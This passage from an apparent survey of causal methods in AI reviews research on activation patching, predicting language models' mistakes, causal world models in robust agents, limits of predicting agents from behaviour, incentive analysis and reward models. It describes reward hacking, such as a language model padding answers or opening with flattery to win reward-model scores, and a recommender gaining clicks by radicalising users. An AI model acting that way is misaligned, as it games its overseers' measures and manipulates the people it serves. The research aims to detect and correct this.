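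The reason is that the activations still contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore carry out the algorithm in the network's place and choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

The researchers showed that a computer can learn such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Anna and Ben met in the park, and Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm chooses between the names based on the order in which they appear. With a complicated nonlinear mapping, the algorithm almost perfectly matched even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not do the task.

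One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as the directions in distributed alignment search. The researchers tested this on small networks that they had trained to use one of two algorithms, which both give the same answer to every input. In the layer trained to hold the algorithm's variables, linear mappings perfectly matched the algorithm that the network had learned, but matched the other only about 65–75% of the time. Nonlinear mappings matched both almost perfectly, so they could not show which algorithm a network used.

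Restricting the mappings to linear ones works only if the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear search could miss. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Another response is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. The main experiment used the same names in the training and test sentences. When the researchers used different names in the test, the match with a random network disappeared, while a trained network with 410 million weights still matched perfectly. The mapping for the random network had apparently memorised facts about particular names. This test separated a network that had learned the task from one that had not, without restricting the mapping.

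### Parasite features

Even linear mappings can find mechanisms that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the woman is". It has an extra neuron whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, but no other neuron receives its output. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

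Suppose the model writes a plural verb when the value along that direction is above zero, and that both sentences have a value of −0.5. The state for "the man" is then (−1, −0.5) and the state for "the woman" is (1, −0.5). If we patch from "the woman" to "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions, each coordinate rises by 1. The new state is (0, 0.5), so the model writes "the man are". The patch created this connection between gender and the verb, but someone who saw only the result could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

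The researchers call this a parasite feature. It combines one direction that separates the inputs with another that changes the output, though the network does not connect the two. They found one for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Their mapping was only slightly more flexible than the one in distributed alignment search, but it had a stronger and more consistent effect.

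Unlike the idea that English verbs depend on gender, their second example was a plausible hypothesis, taken from an interpretability benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might hold a variable that records whether to carry a one. Replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of the activations where replacing the values produced such changes. But when they deleted that part, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after deleting random parts of equal size. The model apparently did not need that part to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

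These checks partly solve the problem. The researchers also compared the directions that separate the inputs with those that change the output. For one genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be the same, but for the parasite features they were at right angles. A high patching score is therefore stronger evidence that a feature is genuine when deleting the feature also harms performance and the two directions coincide.

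### Predicting a model's mistakes

A more demanding test is whether an explanation predicts what the model will do on inputs that nobody used to find it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

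1. Using familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, find the activations that hold a key variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the model on a new input and record those activations.
3. Patch them into the model's runs on several familiar inputs.
4. Check how often the output is what the algorithm predicts. The more often it is, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is to be correct.

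They tested it on five tasks: completing sentences with the right name, judging whether an item's price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. They then made changes that should not matter, such as translating the text or adding typos, and chose ones that made the model less accurate.

They compared the method with two main alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to predict correctness from activations, without first finding out what those activations do. The table gives one result for each task. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

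| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

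Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The lead in the last row is within the margin of error. On unchanged inputs, its advantage was smaller and less consistent. For exam questions, the model's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.81 against 0.79 for counterfactual simulation.

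These results are more favourable to causal features than Nastl and Hardt's results on health and employment data. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues could check by intervention that a feature influenced the output, while Nastl and Hardt had to rely on published research and judgement. The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors also requires the mechanism that produces the answer to stay fixed. The network meets this requirement because its weights stay the same when the inputs change, while the mechanism behind unemployment may differ between states.

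Predicting mistakes could also help researchers choose between explanations. Huang and colleagues found that features with higher patching scores were generally better at predicting whether the model's answer was correct, but this did not hold among features with nearly perfect scores. Some features in early layers passed the patching test but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not it gives the right answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate features have similar patching scores, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

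### How much of a large model this explains

These explanations cover individual tasks, such as choosing a name or comparing prices. The language models in the main experiments, including those in the 2026 work on parasite features, have at most eight billion weights and date from 2024 or earlier. None of the studies measures how much of a frontier model's behaviour such explanations could account for.

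The explanations are incomplete even for the tasks studied. Huang and colleagues had only a partial algorithm for the exam questions, because questions about law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format. That may be why their method was least useful there. Knowing how the model selects option B does not explain how it determines that B is correct, and it could be using many different mechanisms to find the answers.

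Patching also requires someone to propose an algorithm to test. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try. For addition, researchers can start with the method taught in schools, but they have no comparable candidates for how a model plans a long piece of software. Sparse autoencoders extract recurring patterns from activations without a prior hypothesis. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders could also merge unrelated directions into one apparent feature, though they did not test this.

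Patching also requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not usually provide for closed models. Without that access, an outside auditor would have to infer what the model represents from its behaviour alone.

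## What robust agents must already have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is sufficiently robust to changing conditions must have learned a causal world model, meaning a representation of how its environment works that also covers the effects of interventions. Networks that nobody had given a causal graph were already adapting to a wide range of tasks, which had suggested that causal knowledge might be unnecessary. An auditor who can't look inside a system can therefore still learn something about it by watching whether it keeps doing well when conditions change.

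### Why adapting takes causal knowledge

The earlier example with two features shows why. $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the best predictor gives each feature a weight of one half. Suppose that after training, someone adds 2 to every value of $X_2$ and tells the system about it. This does not change $Y$, because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, so the system should subtract 1 from its usual prediction.

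The training data would have looked exactly the same in a world where both features cause $Y$:

$$X_2 = X_1 + M, \qquad Y = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2 + N$$

where $M$ has variance 2 and $N$ has variance ½. In this world, adding 2 to $X_2$ raises $Y$ by 1 on average, so the usual prediction is already right and subtracting 1 would be a mistake. In either world, the wrong response triples the mean squared error, from ½ to 1½. If a system responds correctly, we can tell from its response which way the arrow between $X_2$ and $Y$ points.

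A system that knows about the shift and corrects for it still uses $X_2$, even though $X_2$ is an effect. Its error is half that of a predictor that uses only $X_1$. This makes the theorem compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that discarding non-causal features made predictions worse. The theorem concerns what an agent has to know, and an agent that knows the causal structure can often use effects to predict better.

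### The theorem and its assumptions

A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Suppose an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every shift in a large class. Richens and Everitt prove that its policies then contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. If $P$ is the true probability of a variable's value given its direct causes and $P'$ is the reconstructed one, then

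$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when regret is zero and grows linearly with regret when regret is small. The reconstructed graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack some arrows for weak effects.

The theorem is demanding because of the class of shifts it covers. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 or swapping yes and no. The agent must have low regret after every local intervention on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It must also cope when some of its usual inputs are missing.

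The agent is told which shift has occurred. This strengthens the result, because an agent that isn't told about the shift needs at least as much knowledge as one that is. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them by making random decisions. To choose well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

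The other assumptions concern the task:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. A weather forecast meets this condition, because it doesn't change the weather.
- No single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent could follow that policy and learn nothing.
- The variables include all common causes, and each has a finite number of possible values.
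- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the list of variables and the agent's utility function.

The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned parameter values. For example, if a variable affects the spread of $Y$ but not its average, and the agent's utility depends only on the average, the agent can ignore that variable without any loss. Like the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors, the theorem covers only shifts that are interventions.

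Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. This is much weaker than a common summary of the theorem, which is that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

### Recovering the model by questioning the agent

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a workshop paper, works through a small example whose numbers also fit a medical case. Suppose 30% of people without a certain infection have inflammation, compared with 90% of people with the infection. An agent decides whether to give a painkiller that helps only patients with inflammation and doesn't cure the inflammation. Its utility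 is 1 if it treats a patient with inflammation or doesn't treat a patient without it, and 0 otherwise. We know this utility function but not the two percentages.

1. Tell the agent that doctors have cured the infection in every patient. Only 30% still have inflammation, so the agent withholds the painkiller.
2. Find an intervention that reverses this decision. If every patient had been given inflammation, the agent would treat them all.
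3. Mix the two. Tell the agent that a random share $q$ of the patients had the infection cured and the rest were given inflammation. The share without inflammation is $0.7q$, so the agent withholds the painkiller when $0.7q$ is more than one half.
4. Vary $q$ to find where the decision switches, which is at $q = 5/7$.
5. At that point, the two decisions must be equally good, so exactly half the patients have no inflammation. The share without inflammation among cured patients is therefore $0.5 \div 5/7 = 0.7$.

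We then repeat the procedure with patients who have all been given the infection, mixing them with patients whose inflammation has been removed. The switch comes at $q = 5/9$, so 90% of infected patients have inflammation. The two answers differ, so infection causes inflammation. If inflammation caused infection instead, curing or causing the infection would not have changed inflammation, and both answers would have been the same.

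To find out what causes the infection, we would intervene on its possible causes and use the percentages we have just recovered to interpret the agent's choices. We would repeat this step, working backwards from the utility until we had covered every variable that influences it. We only need to observe the agent's decisions, so the procedure can reveal links between variables that nobody has measured, provided that someone can intervene on them.

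If an agent has some regret, we can only estimate the share without inflammation to within a range. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent may switch anywhere between $q = 0.64$ and $q = 0.79$, so our estimate would fall between 64% and 78%. Halving the regret roughly halves the range, to between 67% and 74%. If the infection lowered the true share only from 70% to 65%, the ranges for infected and uninfected patients would overlap at a regret of 0.1, and we couldn't be sure that the arrow exists.

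Richens and Everitt tested a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. They simulated imperfect agents by calculating the best decision and letting the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When that regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure still found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing.

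This is encouraging evidence that the procedure tolerates error, but the agents were formulas rather than trained systems, and there were only two variables. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's version, the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations of values, and each case needs many queries to locate the switch.

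### Agents that change their environment

The original theorem requires that an agent's decisions not affect its environment, which excludes most of what people usually mean by an agent. Ceriscioli and Mohan's example is a system that controls a lawn sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and its reward is higher if the grass is wet and lower if it uses the sprinkler. The theorem doesn't apply because the system's decision affects whether the grass is wet. Ceriscioli (2026) writes in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that the requirement limits the theorem to a very small set of tasks.

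Richens and Everitt expected that the requirement could be dropped, because it served mainly to simplify their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan then proved that agents which adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions change the environment (*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, NeurIPS 2025). They also identified conditions under which one can use a single robust agent to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

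The workshop paper's procedure for such an extraction assumes an agent with no regret. It also assumes that we already know the direct causes and direct effects of the agent's decision, any other causes of those effects, and how likely each effect is. In the sprinkler example, we would therefore already know the whole graph and what the sprinkler does to the grass, so the procedure would add only the probabilities of the month and the rain. We could learn more from it in a larger environment where most variables are further from the agent's actions.

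Tasks that unfold over time add another difficulty, because causal relations can change from one step to the next. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. If we applied the procedure to two consecutive rainy days, we would conclude that irrigation and soil moisture are unrelated. To avoid this mistake, we need either an agent that can also respond to interventions on the date or a separate round of questions for each season.

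### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies however an agent was trained, so it doesn't imply that engineers should build a causal graph into their systems. It covers an ordinary network that became robust through varied experience as well as a system with an explicit graph. Richens and Everitt add that rewarding an agent for doing well in many environments encourages it to learn causal knowledge, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the training data are compatible with several causal models, the agent can't learn which one is right.

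Some researchers are nevertheless building causal structure into their systems. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents each shift as an intervention on an explicit causal model, and has the agent track how likely each possible environment is while it plans. It proves that a mathematical property that standard planning methods rely on still holds under this extra uncertainty. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a module that arranges a learned world model's internal variables into a causal graph, and reports that the module improves generalisation and makes counterfactual predictions more consistent. These gains are evidence that the module helps, but they don't show that an explicit graph is the best approach, because more varied training might have achieved the same gains with similar resources.

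The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could read the learned model. An agent could be just an enormous table of the best decision for every possible shift. The table for the painkiller example would include the instruction to switch at $q = 5/7$, and we could calculate from it that 70% of uninfected patients have no inflammation. But the table has no entry for infection causing inflammation, and the agent never uses that fact. Richens and Everitt describe a robust policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and this table meets that description.

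They are more hopeful about the uses of such an agent. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to one study, did not improve understanding of the underlying biochemistry. If a system is capable and robust enough, they argue, we can always extract an interpretable causal model of whatever it controls. This is true under their assumptions, but the model is interpretable only if its variables are, and people have to supply the list of variables. Nobody has such a list for a robot that learns from camera images, and the methods for learning one from raw data failed in the light tunnel.

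Critics consider formal definitions of harm and fairness impractical because the causal models they need are hard to obtain. Richens and Everitt also suggest that the extracted models could support these definitions. However, the procedure recovers only a graph and probabilities, while counterfactual definitions such as counterfactual fairness also need the model's structural equations.

A causal model can serve good and bad goals equally well. Richens and Everitt prove, as a converse to their main result, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a low-regret policy for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model.

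### Pearl's claim and language models

Pearl argued that a system trained only on observational data can't answer questions about interventions, and that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. The theorem supports the second claim to the extent that human-level AI has to be robust. It doesn't depend on the first claim, because it applies whatever data the agent was trained on. An agent might have gained its causal knowledge from experiments, text or assumptions built into its design.

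Together, the two results imply a limit on what training can achieve. Suppose a system has seen only labelled examples from one environment, and the label $Y$ causes the feature $X$. To be robust to shifts in both, it must have learned that $Y$ causes $X$ and not the reverse, but its data fit either direction. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside an ordinary learning problem. Unlabelled examples from a new environment can help. If an intervention there has changed the frequency of $Y$, and the distribution of $X$ has changed with it, then $Y$ must influence $X$.

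Pearl has accepted that his restriction no longer holds for systems trained on text. Researchers still dispute whether language models infer causal relations or repeat statements from their training text. Richens and Everitt cite both sides as they stood in 2023. Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models achieved the best accuracy to date on benchmarks of causal reasoning. Zečević and colleagues replied in *Causal Parrots* that such models may talk about causality without being causal.

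A benchmark question about whether smoking causes cancer can't distinguish causal reasoning from recall, because the answer appears in many documents. A better test would describe an invented machine, including which parts affect which, and ask what happens if someone holds one part still. An even better test would give the model only data about the machine and require it to work out which parts affect which. The models the two sides discussed in 2023 are long out of date, so their results are weak evidence of how current models would do on either test.

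The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because even a high benchmark score doesn't bound a model's regret after every local intervention. A model could answer 95% of the questions correctly by recall and still choose badly after an unfamiliar intervention. A model that fails to meet the theorem's standard may also still have causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model.

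Evidence from inside a network can be more direct. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed a representation of the board, although its training data contained only sequences of moves. When the researchers changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board positions that could not have occurred in training. The representation resembles a causal model of the game, but Othello has a few fixed rules, and every game in the training data followed them.

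### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

To extract a full causal model, we need to see how an agent responds to every local intervention. But before a company releases a system, it usually knows only how the system behaved in training and in a limited number of tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what we can conclude from that behaviour.

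They assume that the system has an internal causal model and chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model. A system is weakly predictable after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because that decision would be worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

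Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the system nor the observer can tell them apart. The system is then used for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers in training and what two possible internal models predict for the new patients.

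| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers in training | First model, level fixed at 1 | Second model, level fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | With B | With B | With B |
| 2 | 0 | With B | With neither | With A |
| 3 | 0 | With A | With B | With A |
| 4 | 1 | With either | With either | With either |
| 5 | 0 | With neither | With B | With A |
| Share recovering with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
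| Share recovering with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The two models match on everything that happened in training, so a system guided by either would have preferred treatment B. For the new patients, a system with the first model would choose B again, but one with the second would choose A. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never at level 1 in training.

Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and their results at level 1 are known. All of them recover with B and half recover with A, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. The other 60% might all recover with A and not with B, or the reverse, so B's advantage in the system's internal model could be anything from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points. Bellot and colleagues express these limits as minimum advantages of −0.4 for B over A and −0.8 for A over B. Because both are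 negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, meaning that for each one, some internal model that fits the observations reaches it. Watching the system treat more patients of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from a condition those patients were never in.

### What makes an agent more predictable

We can learn more from behaviour when the new condition was already common in training. If the recovery rates at level 1 stayed the same but more than two thirds of patients naturally had that level, B's advantage among them would outweigh even the worst possibility for the rest, so the observer could rule out treatment A.

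Observing the system in several environments can also tighten the limits. For example, if the new patients will have both their blood pressure and their diet fixed, earlier experiments that fixed only one of the two can still help, as long as the system's internal model is also correct for those experiments.

Knowledge of the causal graph can help too. Bellot and colleagues consider a measured variable that accounts for all the confounding between blood pressure and recovery, and show that the limits become narrower if the system knows this as well. In the simplest case, with no confounding, the recovery rates among patients who naturally have level 1 would also apply to patients whose blood pressure a drug has fixed at that level. Treatment B would then have a 50-point advantage, and the observer could rule out A.

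Vague information about the shift has the opposite effect. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, its past behaviour puts no limits on what it might decide. Data from the new environment restore some limits. In one version of the example, the system moves to older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40% in training. The lower limit for B over A is then −0.55, while the lower limit for A over B stays at −1, the lowest possible value. Bellot and colleagues note that these limits are not exact, so the system may be more predictable than the limits suggest.

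Behaviour reveals even less about whether a system's decisions are fair according to its internal model. Bellot and colleagues define a fairness gap as how much changing a person's group would change expected utility, according to that model. If a group's average utility is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4, whatever the system has done in the past. A gap of zero is always possible, so an observer can never prove from behaviour alone that the decisions are unfair according to the model. Nor can an observer show that they are close to fair. An auditor can still measure how a hiring system responds to different names, because that only requires observing its outputs. Behaviour does set informative limits on harm, defined as making someone worse off than another decision would have.

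What the observer can infer also depends on assumptions about the system. If the system's internal model can differ slightly from reality, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the limits in the original example widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system only roughly maximises utility, the observer cannot rule out a treatment unless the alternative is better by a clear margin.

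The system might also have learned to pursue something slightly different from what its developers measured. Bellot and colleagues suppose it optimises its own concept of a patient's progress, which is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is positive. The limits are then −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the system's goal relates to the official measure, both limits fall to −1, and we can't rule out any decision after the shift, even if the system had a perfect record in training.

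## Analysing and correcting an agent's incentives

An agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do in new conditions, but its developers also know what they reward it for. They can use that knowledge in a causal influence diagram to work out which parts of the world the agent could gain by controlling. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides tests that we can apply to such a diagram before the agent is trained.

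### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximise, and a chance node is anything else in its environment. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. Adding the agent's policy as the equation for the decision turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

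An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ is a way for it to gain utility. To define this, suppose the agent acts as usual, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. Call the resulting utility $U_{X_d}$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and from $X$ to the utility. If the decision can't affect $X$, the agent can't control it, and if $X$ doesn't affect the utility, the agent gains nothing by controlling it. Even when there is such a path, the incentive may not exist, because that also depends on the equations.

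An earlier definition of incentives also counted variables that an agent would benefit from controlling but can't. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argues that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. For example, a system that recommends posts might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it can't change the opinions they arrived with.

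### The content recommender

A system that chooses which posts to show users can change their opinions, which is the main worry in an example from Everitt and colleagues. Suppose the system shows a user either two calm posts or two provocative ones. With their original opinions, the user has a 40% chance of clicking on a calm post and a 30% chance of clicking on a provocative one. Seeing the first provocative post hardens the user's opinions, which raises the chance of a click on the second to 60%.

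| Posts | Expected clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Two calm | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Two provocative | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

If clicks are the reward, the system does best by showing provocative posts. The diagram contains a path from posts to opinions to clicks, so a control incentive on opinions is possible. The incentive does exist here, because expected clicks would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 if the system showed the provocative posts but the user's opinions stayed as they would have been after calm ones.

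The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, and the system does best by showing calm posts. The company gets 0.1 fewer clicks per user.

The remedy works only if the predictions reflect the users' original opinions. In records of users who saw two provocative posts, the average click rate is 45%, so a model trained on those records would predict 0.9 clicks for two provocative posts, and the system would choose them again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own.

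Even with good predictions, the system may change people's opinions. A user who already clicks on half of all provocative posts would receive two of them under the new reward, and might become more extreme. That change would not affect the system's reward, so the system has no incentive to cause or avoid it. The definition of a control incentive does not cover such side effects.

Another test checks for response incentives, which exist when every optimal policy would react to a change in some variable. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school applicants attended, and the school affects their grades, but gender does not. Every optimal predictor therefore violates counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but not necessarily with respect to gender. Withholding the name of the school removes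 the incentive to respond to race. Developers sometimes want a response incentive, for instance on a button that shuts the system down.

### Counterfactual harm

These tests show what an agent could gain by influencing someone, but not whether the person would be worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. If the agent took action $a$ with outcome $y$, and the default is $\bar{a}$, the harm is

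$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, Y_{\bar{a}}) - U(a, y)\} \;\big|\; a, y\big]$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility, and $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome the default would have produced. Taking the maximum with zero stops a benefit to one patient from cancelling out harm to another.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. An agent that maximises recoveries is indifferent between them. But if the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody. Half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. An agent that maximises $U - \lambda h$, for any positive $\lambda$, therefore prefers Treatment 1.

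Ordinary caution does not have the same effect. In another example, an assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add 10 dollars. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because it treats the market's swings as effects of its own actions. More generally, Richens and colleagues prove that when outcomes matter enough to the user, any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action after some distribution shift. This holds even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The theorem doesn't show how common such shifts are.

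They also applied the definition to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole. The dose with the largest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day, and a heavy penalty on harm reduced it to 17.3 mg. A slightly lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. These figures depend on the model's equations, which can't be determined from trial data alone. In the disease example, a perfect trial of Treatment 2 would show that 80% of patients recover with it and 50% without it, but the share it harms could still be anything from zero to 20%.

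A common objection is that the result depends on the default. Suppose a hospital already gives everyone Treatment 2, so that this is the default, and a patient's response to one treatment is independent of their response to the other. Then 80% × 20% = 16% of patients would recover with Treatment 2 but die with Treatment 1. Treatment 1, which harmed nobody under the previous default, now has an expected harm of 0.16.

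*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues reply that this rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Both definitions require choosing a default. The choice is easier when an AI system advises an expert, because the natural comparison is with the expert working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this comparison, so its system can cause harm only where the expert would have been right unaided.

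### Reward models and spurious correlations

The recommender's reward was a count of clicks, but nobody can count how good a language model's answers are. Developers therefore train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. If it gives answer $y$ to question $x$ a score of $r(x, y)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

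where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an effective but unintended way to earn reward. If people often preferred longer answers in the training data, the reward model may give high scores for length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links reward hacking to causal misidentification, in which a model does well on its training data without identifying the causal structure behind them. On this view, a reward model that favours length or flattery is like an image classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture around them.

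### Penalising the spurious feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise a reward model if its scores depend on a feature that the developer has named. For length, they sort the answers into bins from short to long and compare the distributions of scores in every pair of bins. The reward model minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m, m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

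The first term trains the model to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the rejected answer $y_l$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. An unconditional version applies the penalty to all answers together, while a conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers.

To test the method on flattery, they created training data in which 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones began with "Yes, you are right". They then trained the language model Llama-3 8B and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers to 92.67% of the questions. That share fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

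The measure may exaggerate the improvement because it counts a question only if all 50 of its answers include the phrase. The users in these prompts suggested the correct answer, so the experiment tested whether the model had picked up a verbal habit rather than whether it agreed with false claims.

In another test, the models classified reviews after training on data that linked positive reviews to a single topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and raised accuracy from 59–79% to at least 94%. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, the conditional penalty left the least bias but reduced average accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty raised average accuracy to 88.0% but left more bias.

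Wang and colleagues' causal diagram has an arrow from the spurious feature to the human rating. If raters do favour long answers, length is a cause of the rating, and a reward model that perfectly identified the causes of ratings would still use it. Length is spurious only in relation to the quality that the developer wanted the raters to judge, which can't be identified from the ratings alone. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

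### Training on causal and neutral pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for making reward models less sensitive to spurious features without having to name those features. Crome uses a large language model to identify the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. Crome also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. For example, two answers about tax should get the same score on a question about volcanoes, even if one is longer, because neither helps with the question.

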